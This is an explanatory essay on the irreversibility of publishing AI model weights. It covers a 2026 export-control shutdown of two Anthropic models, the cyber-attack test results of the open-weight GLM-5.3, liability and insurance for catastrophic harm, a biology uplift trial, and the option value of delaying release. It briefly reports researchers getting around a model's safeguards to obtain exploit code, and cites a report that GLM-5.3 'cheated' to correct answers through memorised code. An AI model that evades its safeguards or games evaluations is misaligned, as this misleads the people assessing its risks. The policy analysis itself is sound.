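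On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). The order was an export control directive, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from leaving the country.

The US directive did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

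The government was worried about a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In one instance the model wrote code showing how to exploit a security flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

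The government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users around the world on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Control over a hosted model has limits too. The shutdown stopped people from using the models, but it didn't erase the answers they already had. If Anthropic was right about the other models, an attacker could have found the same flaws without Fable 5.

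Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 six weeks later, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, Z.ai offered it as a hosted model and restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of the AI governance organisation Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

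For those two weeks, Z.ai could have switched GLM-5.3 off, as Anthropic had done with its models in June. It then released the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports. The same problem would now have very different consequences:

| What the developer might want to do | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | GLM-5.3 after the release of its weights |
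|---|---|---|
| Stop people from using the model | Anthropic disabled it for all customers | Z.ai can close only its own service |
| Improve the safeguards | Anthropic added a classifier before Fable 5 returned | Holders decide whether to install any update |
| Choose who has access | Mythos 5 returned first to approved American organisations | Anyone can download the file |
| Look for misuse | Anthropic can examine requests on its service | Z.ai sees only requests to its own service |

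In one test, GLM-5.3, the model that Z.ai could no longer withdraw, appeared about as capable of attacking software as a model that Anthropic had never released widely. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, which it had announced in April. The models tried to build complete attacks on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). The gap is small enough to be chance, because the two counts would often differ by nine or ten if the attempts were independent and both models had the same true success rate.

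In a second test, which measured whether a model could take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Tom's Hardware reports that two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did not succeed on any. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 also combined two known flaws into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40.

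Anthropic gains if customers and regulators come to distrust open weights, because it competes with Z.ai, sells access to hosted models and has called for more government testing of powerful models. It also designed some of the tests. However, other testers found something similar. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier. That comparison included American models available only to vetted users.

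Irregular, a security research company, tested the released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate and somewhat different assessment.

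Irregular also found that memorisation may have raised some of these scores. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what someone has changed, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Memorisation does not explain all of Anthropic's results, because in other sessions its researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and turn them into a working attack. But human experts took part in those sessions, which makes them weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

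On this evidence, GLM-5.3 was close to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely four months earlier, but well behind the best models of its time. No source here links it to a major attack. If someone uses it to carry one out, Z.ai will not be able to respond as Anthropic did in June.

Irreversibility also has advantages for users. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight because of an order that did not apply to many of them. A company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines doesn't face that risk. Z.ai argued that advanced cyber defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just a limited number of companies. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had identified across 269 open-source projects. Defenders who hold the weights can keep using them for this work whatever happens to Z.ai or its relations with their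 government.

### Do old weights stop mattering?

Nobody can take back a file of model weights once it is published or stolen, but the file may do little harm if few people can run it or if newer models have made it obsolete.

Large models need expensive hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. Published figures for the model's size differ, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 640 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they take up 160 gigabytes, which is still too much for most laptops but fits on a single server with several AI chips.

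This keeps out casual users more than determined ones. A criminal group or a government can buy a server or rent one by the hour. The smaller version of GLM-5.3 needed only $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices to build its attack. Hardware also tends to get cheaper. If the price of a suitable machine halved every two years, one that costs $200,000 today would cost $25,000 in six years. The file would be just as capable, and more people could afford to run it.

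Old models fall behind quickly. CAISI called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, then found that Kimi K3 outperformed it. By mid-September, GLM-5.3 led. Most people who want a capable open-weight model will choose a recent one, so deleting every copy of GLM-5.2 today would do little to hinder attackers who can download GLM-5.3.

That is a good reason not to worry much about any particular old model. It is less reassuring about open-weight models as a whole, because an old model becomes unimportant only when people can download a better one. Withdrawing a model will not reduce the best capability available to everyone, which can still increase with new releases.

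A published model can also improve after release. People can fine-tune it on new data, connect it to better tools or give it more time to work on a problem. A developer's tests at release measure what the model can do with the methods available then, and the same weights may do more a few years later.

Whether an old capability stays dangerous depends on the defenses against it. A model that can attack today's version of Chrome becomes less useful once Google has fixed the flaws it relies on and people have installed the update. Defenders can also use newer models to find such flaws first. Old hacking models should therefore generally become less useful over time, although many hospitals, factories and homes run equipment that nobody updates.

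Other capabilities do not depend on staying ahead of an opponent. If a model could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, a better model would not make its instructions less accurate. Developing and distributing a vaccine against a new disease takes months at best. The model would be about as dangerous ten years after its release as on the first day, unless vaccines, treatments or controls on laboratory materials had improved.

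## Which harms cannot be undone or paid for?

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, but the release does not by itself hurt anyone. Harm follows only if someone wants to cause it, gets real help from the model and succeeds in the physical world or on someone else's computers. A person who downloads a model to plan an epidemic still needs a laboratory, materials and skill, and other people have several chances to stop the plan after the download.

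The spread of a capability can also be permanent when the harm it leads to is reversible, or the other way around. If criminals use a published model to write phishing messages that steal card details, nobody can recall the model, but banks can refund the victims. If a hosted model's advice helps a poisoner kill someone, the developer can close the poisoner's account and still has full control of the model, but nobody can reverse the death.

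How bad it is to lose control of the weights therefore depends on the harm that results. People call a harm "irreversible" for at least three different reasons.

### What does "irreversible" mean?

Sometimes nothing can restore what was lost. Death is the clearest example, and the extinction of a species is another.

In other cases restoration is possible but costs more than anyone can pay. After a large release of radioactive material, workers can remove contaminated soil and build new homes elsewhere, but the work may cost far more than the company responsible is worth. Whether a harm is irreversible in this sense depends on who is paying and how long people can wait.

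People also call a harm irreversible when they can repair each instance but the cause persists, so the harm can recur. A hospital can restore its computers from backups after an attack, but the attackers still have their tools. Published model weights can be such a cause. For example, taking down abusive images made with an altered image generator does not stop anyone from making more.

The harm from an epidemic could be impossible to undo or pay for. Epidemics kill people, the pathogen may keep circulating, and the damage may cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

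In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) argues that calling a harm irreversible proves little on its own. He points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but people don't generally think wisdom teeth need special protection.

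Sunstein argues that irreversibility is usually a matter of degree, depending on how much it would cost to reverse a change. He calls it an "amplifier" because it makes a serious harm worse, though a trivial harm remains trivial. Some goods are also irreplaceable. People would not pay an unlimited amount to save a species, but they do not regard its extinction as equivalent to losing a sum of money. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) adds that a repair may be possible but inadequate, and that outsiders may never know whether it was adequate.

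An argument against releasing a model's weights has to rest on the size of the possible harm, how likely it is, and whether anything could replace what people would lose. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because publishing a model that can only write nursery rhymes is just as irreversible as publishing one that can help design a weapon.

Both options in a decision can also lead to irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Similarly, if a developer withholds a model that would have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier, some patients may die during that year. A developer therefore has to compare the likely losses from releasing a model with those from withholding it.

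For irreversible harms whose size and likelihood are unknown, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes the principle of paying something now to keep the ability to prevent them later. Another principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends this second principle by arguing that people sometimes underrate very large losses, and that politicians may delay when the costs of acting come immediately and the benefits much later.

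In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential disaster as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work for such risks because nobody would get the chance to learn from the error. Bank regulators, by contrast, could review their rules after the bank failures of 2023.

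Bostrom's argument rules out learning from an existential disaster itself, but people may still learn from smaller accidents and near misses that are similar enough to it. Most of the harms people expect from published models are not existential. A severe epidemic, for example, would leave many survivors, who could write better rules for the next model.

### Could anyone pay for a pandemic?

The bank in the worked example had arranged in advance to absorb its losses. An AI developer would need a similar arrangement for the harm its models might do to other people.

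In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16tn, or roughly 90% of a year's output. Lost output made up nearly half of this. They valued 625,000 deaths at $7m each, or about $4.4tn in total, and the rest was lasting damage to physical and mental health.

This estimate is rough because Cutler and Summers made it in the first year of the pandemic. More than a million Americans eventually died, but the economy recovered faster than forecasters had expected. The pandemic also had nothing to do with AI, so the figure only shows how large a loss of this kind can be in one country.

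OpenAI is among the most valuable companies whose main business is developing AI. In September 2026 it was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4tn, according to a Reuters story citing Bloomberg (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). This is less than a tenth of the estimated $16tn loss, and OpenAI could pay even less than its valuation, which reflects the profits investors expect. Few investors would pay that price for a company that courts might hold responsible for a pandemic. Larger technology companies such as Alphabet also develop AI, but none is worth close to $16tn.

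Nuclear power is a precedent for sharing the cost of a disaster across an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares AI with four industries and finds nuclear power the closest parallel, because an accident could cause more damage than any industry could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it.

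Each American nuclear site carries $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158m per reactor, plus a possible surcharge. The insurance and contributions come to roughly $16bn altogether, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

| Amount | US dollars | Share of the pandemic estimate |
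|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Summers's estimate for the US | 16tn | 100% |
| Valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026 | 1.4tn | 9% |
| Pooled cover for a US nuclear accident | 0.016tn | 0.1% |

The American nuclear cover may be too small even for nuclear accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5tn yen, then about $190bn, which is more than ten times that cover. As Kierans and colleagues note, a cap on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do.

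Like AI developers, banks could not pay for all the damage a catastrophe they caused would do. The Basel Committee's median estimate of the cost of a banking crisis is 63% of a year's output, not far below Cutler and Summers's figure for the pandemic.

But more of the pandemic loss cannot be repaired. Economists base figures such as $7m per death on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. A government can use these figures to decide how much to spend on prevention. Paying the same sum after a death may support a family, but it does not bring the person back. Even a developer with $16tn could therefore not recover from a pandemic the way a bank recovers from bad loans.

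### What could liability and insurance change?

A firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause has too little financial reason to prevent that harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay more than it owns.

Suppose a developer has $50bn of assets and plans to publish a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1tn of harm. Further testing and changes would cost $2bn and halve that chance. This would reduce the expected harm by 0.5% of $1tn, or $5bn, so the work is worth doing. But the developer can lose at most $50bn, so the work would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.5% of that, or $250m. On purely financial grounds, it should skip the work. If victims could trace the harm to the developer only one time in five, its expected saving would fall to $50m.

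Company managers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations, criminal law and concern for other people. The example shows only that the threat of damages adds little to these reasons when the possible harm far exceeds what the firm is worth.

Existing negligence law does not solve this problem. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat operator negligent for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs did not have one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost. A court that used the same reasoning would probably find our developer negligent for skipping $2bn of work that would have prevented $5bn of expected harm, but it still could not collect more than $50bn.

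Kierans and colleagues propose that AI developers document how they manage risks and that a federal body certify their practices, possibly with a cap on liability as an incentive to take part. They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that protected its weights badly would be liable for what a thief did with them, which would give developers a stronger reason to spend money on security.

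A liability cap weakens a firm's incentive to prevent very large harms, because the firm pays nothing more once the damage exceeds the cap. In the nuclear industry, federal regulators also license and inspect reactors, so preventing accidents does not depend on liability alone. A cap for AI without comparable supervision could leave developers with less reason to be careful than they have now.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked much greater harm than it could have paid for. If careless work has a 2% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.1% chance of causing $1tn of harm, the expected catastrophic loss is $1bn. A court would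 have to add $50bn to the damages for the small accident to cover that expected loss, since 2% of $50bn is $1bn.

In this example, the punitive damages alone would take everything the developer owns. The scheme also works only if a small accident happens first and someone can trace it to the developer. Weil and other writers therefore support compulsory insurance. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends it partly because insurers could act somewhat like regulators. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer's work, charge more for a riskier model or refuse to cover it.

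Insurers have limited funds. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had a little over $700bn in capital at the end of 2024. That capital must also cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they insure. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums.

Published weights are also difficult to insure. The insurer of a power station can inspect it every year and threaten to cancel the policy if the operator becomes careless. But cancelling a developer's policy after it has published a model does not remove any of the copies, so the insurer would have to judge years of possible misuse before the release. Compulsory insurance would then work mainly by stopping releases that insurers consider too risky to cover. It would also pay some victims, but nowhere near enough after a pandemic.

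### How does the EU's code treat irreversible harm?

European regulators' guidance for AI developers already covers how hard a harm is to reverse. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It explains how developers can identify "systemic" risks, which are large risks that come from these models' capabilities and can spread widely.

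The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk and six contributing ones in an appendix. One of the six is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers both permanent changes and lasting ones that "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". A separate list of possible sources of risk includes a developer's release strategy and how easily people can remove a model's safeguards.

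This criterion probably has a modest effect. Developers consider the characteristics when they decide which risks count as systemic, but they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Difficulty of reversal therefore matters mostly for other risks. Under the code, developers should allow a safety margin when they later decide whether a risk is acceptable, but there is no stricter standard for irreversible harm.

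The code's reporting deadlines also depend on more than whether a harm is permanent. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death. The developer can treat an incident as resolved after taking steps to rectify the harm "if possible" and to reduce the related risks, which sensibly allows for harm that nobody can rectify. However, the code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the responses to an unacceptable risk, and neither would remove existing copies of published weights.

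### Do models help people cause such harm?

The size of a possible catastrophe is weak evidence of how much AI models raise its probability. For biological weapons, developers have mostly relied on tests of what a model knows. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Failing to rule out this help is a weaker finding than showing that the models provide it.

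Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance and with a harmless virus on tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

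The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also completed more of the steps in each task on average. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

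The results were weak partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to succeed. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process.

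Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are now more than a year old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. The trial is still the best public evidence on what novices can do with a model in a real laboratory, and it suggests that scores on written biology tests overstate how much models help novices.

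Anthropic later reported in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking to cause harm, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding that it could help such groups is compatible with the trial, because a trained team can notice a model's mistakes and already has the practical skills that novices lack. But this is a company's assessment of its own hosted model, and it does not show what open-weight models can do in biology, since the close match between GLM-5.3 and an earlier Anthropic model was in hacking.

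Even a small increase in the probability of an attack could justify expensive precautions if the harm is large enough. Suppose that a deliberate epidemic costing $16tn has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and that widely available models make it 1.4 times as likely. The expected loss would rise by $6.4bn a year. But this result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the trial does not support using 1.4 in this way, because an attack requires more than success on a laboratory task.

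As of early October 2026, no one has publicly traced a catastrophe to published weights. This is some evidence that catastrophes are not easy to cause with the models available so far. The evidence is weaker for newer models, which people have had for only weeks or months. Investigators also might not be able to tell that an attacker had used a model on a private machine.

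## How does irreversibility change the decision to release a model?

Nobody has measured how likely published weights are to contribute to a catastrophe, so a developer has to decide on each release without knowing that risk. It can publish the weights now, or host the model for a while and decide later. Only hosting leaves the developer free to change its mind, because it can't take back published weights. In the 1970s, economists worked out how this kind of asymmetry should affect a decision, using examples such as whether to clear a forest.

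### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving the natural environment and developing it when development is permanent. In the simplest version, an owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. The owner doesn't yet know what each use will be worth in the second period, but will find out before it starts. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

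A conventional cost-benefit study replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and then picks the use with the higher total. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admits to having done this. The method assumes the owner must settle everything today. An owner who waits to learn the values can pick the better use in each case, which on average is worth at least as much as committing to the use that looked best beforehand. In symbols, if A and B are the uncertain values of the two uses and E is the average over possible outcomes, then E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

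In an example from the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, keeping a forest for two periods is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Clearing it after the first period is worth 140 either way. An owner who commits now to keeping the forest for both periods gets 320 or 60, but one who waits to find out what it contains before deciding whether to clear it gets 320 or 140.

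Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to learn before taking an irreversible step. It depends on three conditions: the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the developer may learn something before the next decision. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, the quasi-option value is zero.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. By waiting, the firm gives up the first year's sale but avoids owning a factory that loses money if the price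 falls.

### A release decision with numbers

The same method works for model weights. In this invented example, an open release is worth 10 to society in each of two periods. Hosted access is worth only 6 per period because some users need to adapt the model or run it privately. We assume hosted access does no harm. The model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it is, publishing the weights causes harm of 500, of which 50 falls in the first period. Hosting the model for one period reveals whether it is dangerous.

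| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − 2% × 500 | 10 |
| Host for both periods | 6 + 6 | 12 |
| Host first, then release only if safe | 6 + 98% × 10 + 2% × 6 | 15.92 |
| Release now, if recall were possible | 10 + 98% × 10 − 2% × 50 | 18.8 |

Hosting the model first has an expected value 5.92 higher than releasing it now. A developer that only asked whether a release would do more good than harm would still release now, because that also has a positive expected value. Releasing now would be the best choice if the developer could recall the weights after the first period, so hosting first is better here only because nobody can recall them.

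Postponing release is worth 5.92 more than releasing now. The developer would gain 2 of that even if it learned nothing, because hosting for both periods is worth 12 and releasing now is worth 10. The other 3.92 is the quasi-option value, which comes from the 98% chance that the developer finds the model safe and can gain an extra 4 by publishing it. Fisher treats the environmental economists' option value and Dixit and Pindyck's as equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes them. The environmental economists' version measures the value of learning (3.92 here), while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the whole net gain from postponing (5.92).

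Irreversibility greatly reduces the risk that a developer should accept. In this example, releasing now is the best choice only if the chance of danger is below about 0.8%, but that threshold would rise to about 7% if the developer could recall the weights. Between 0.8% and 1.6%, releasing now is better than hosting the model for both periods but worse than waiting to decide, so a study that ignored the option to wait would wrongly recommend immediate release.

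Hosting first also makes the decision less sensitive to numbers nobody knows. If the chance of danger is 4% instead of 2%, the value of releasing now falls from 10 to 0, but the value of hosting first falls only from 15.92 to 15.84. If the harm is 5,000 instead of 500, releasing now is worth −80 and hosting first is still worth 15.92.

These results assume that the first period reveals every danger. If it reveals only half of them, and a missed danger still causes the full 500 of harm, then hosting first and releasing after an all-clear is worth 10.96, less than the 12 from hosting for both periods. The developer should then keep hosting regardless of what it finds, so the information has no value. In this example, the trial period is useful only if it reveals more than about 60% of dangers. In practice, watching a hosted model may reveal little about what people could do with altered copies.

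A delay also has no option value if the developer has already decided to publish. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies firms adopting AI, similarly argues that a pilot project preserves an option only if the firm still has a decision to make afterwards. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 had option value only if a bad test result could have led the company to withhold the weights or postpone again. Even if not, the delay could still have given Z.ai time to improve the safeguards.

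Developers have varied widely in how long they wait to release a model's weights after announcing or hosting it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of its largest weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it began hosting the model in July 2026. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss had no such gap. These figures show how long people outside the company had to find problems before the weights were released. They understate the time available for private testing, because a developer can test a model before announcing it.

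### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how people should act now if they expect to learn more later. When the choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information makes waiting more attractive, because someone who has waited can still act on what they learn. It adds nothing to the value of the irreversible step. So if waiting is already the best choice, expecting to learn more cannot make committing better.

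The answer is less clear when people choose an amount. In one of Epstein's models, a person decides how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. Expecting better information gives the person a reason to save more, since there will be a chance to invest the savings well, but also a reason to save less, since they will waste less later and can worry less about the future. Which effect is larger depends on how averse the person is to risk. In another model, a firm orders machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price can lead it to order more machines or fewer.

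Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than Epstein's results suggest, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Fisher had helped to discover the result they were defending. The disagreement has little bearing on a single release, because publishing a particular set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, and Epstein's first result covers such choices. Epstein's other results matter more for budgets. For instance, a government that expects to learn soon which defences work might reasonably set aside less money for them now.

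Epstein also assumed that information arrives over time regardless of what people decide. But releasing a model can itself produce information, because outside researchers with the weights can study the model in ways a hosted service does not allow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, counts this in favour of publishing current models. MIRI (2024) nevertheless told the US government that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

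Evidence from a release comes too late to change the decision about that model, but it can inform the decision about the next one. This is a reason to publish a weaker model first and study what happens. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published four progressively larger versions and looked for misuse between releases.

### What if a rival publishes anyway?

Now suppose that a rival will publish an equivalent model after the first period with probability q, whatever the developer does. If the model is dangerous, the rival's release causes the remaining 450 of harm. This reduces the expected value of waiting by 2% × 450 × q, or 9q, so waiting is worth 15.92 − 9q. Releasing now is still worth 10, because the developer's own release would already have caused the harm. Releasing now is therefore better than waiting if q exceeds about 0.66.

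This result is fragile because the rival may be making the same calculation. If two developers have equivalent models, the outcome is worth 15.92 if both wait and 10 if both publish at once. Each should publish only if it thinks the other is more than 66% likely to publish, so both could end up publishing even though neither wanted to.

The developers can make that less likely by talking to each other. In the example, the first developer knows whether its model is dangerous by the end of the first period, before the rival publishes. If it shares that finding and the rival acts on it, the rival's release no longer causes the harm that made waiting seem pointless. A developer that treats q as fixed overlooks this option.

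Competition makes it harder to wait, even when everyone would gain from waiting. Gollier and Treich (2003), who studied when economic theory justifies precaution, conclude that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. The figures in the example are gains and losses to society, and a company may not count all of them. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, releasing now would look worth 19 and would beat waiting even without a rival. Commey points out that companies can also be too reluctant to release weights, because a hosted model brings in subscription revenue whether or not hosting makes anyone safer.

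People can get an equivalent model from a rival's release, by stealing weights, or by training a copy on a hosted model's answers, and some groups can do this faster than others. Commey models the release decision using this difference. In its illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so a release would give new access to a larger share of the defenders. It would also help amateur attackers, who would otherwise have had little chance of finding a substitute.

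With these figures, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and publish later. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, and keeping the model hosted is clearly worse than either. When Commey varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations, publishing with safeguards came first in 44% of them and permanent hosting in 18%. With wider ranges, permanent hosting's share rose to 32%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities.

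Commey includes irreversibility as a fixed penalty of 0.38 units on a release with safeguards. In the baseline case, that penalty would have to nearly double before permanent hosting scored higher than such a release. The developer in this model commits to a policy at the start and never learns anything that could change it. The model therefore leaves out quasi-option value, and probably understates the value of hosting to a developer that could decide again later.

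### Marginal risk

A common test for open releases is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. In the rival example, if the rival is certain to publish, expected harm is 9 when the developer waits and 10 when it releases now, so the developer's release adds only 1, for the harm in the first period.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers studying a particular misuse should ask what people could do with existing tools, how well existing defences work, and how much an open model changes either. A model that can write phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already write them easily and email filters catch most of them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk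 of open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The report predates models such as GLM-5.3, so its conclusion is now mainly of historical interest.

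Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes. Blocking a model does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one from another site. A problem arises when each developer compares its model with the latest one available, because each release then raises the baseline for the next.

Suppose the models already available create a 0.1% annual chance of some disaster, and a developer may publish a new model if it raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. A first release that raises it by the full tenth brings it to 0.11%, which seems a negligible increase. After 25 such releases, all allowed under the rule, the chance is about 1.1% a year, nearly eleven times the original.

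The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review led by Bengio, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk, then comparing marginal risk with it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes comparing each open release with earlier ones as a "slippery slope".

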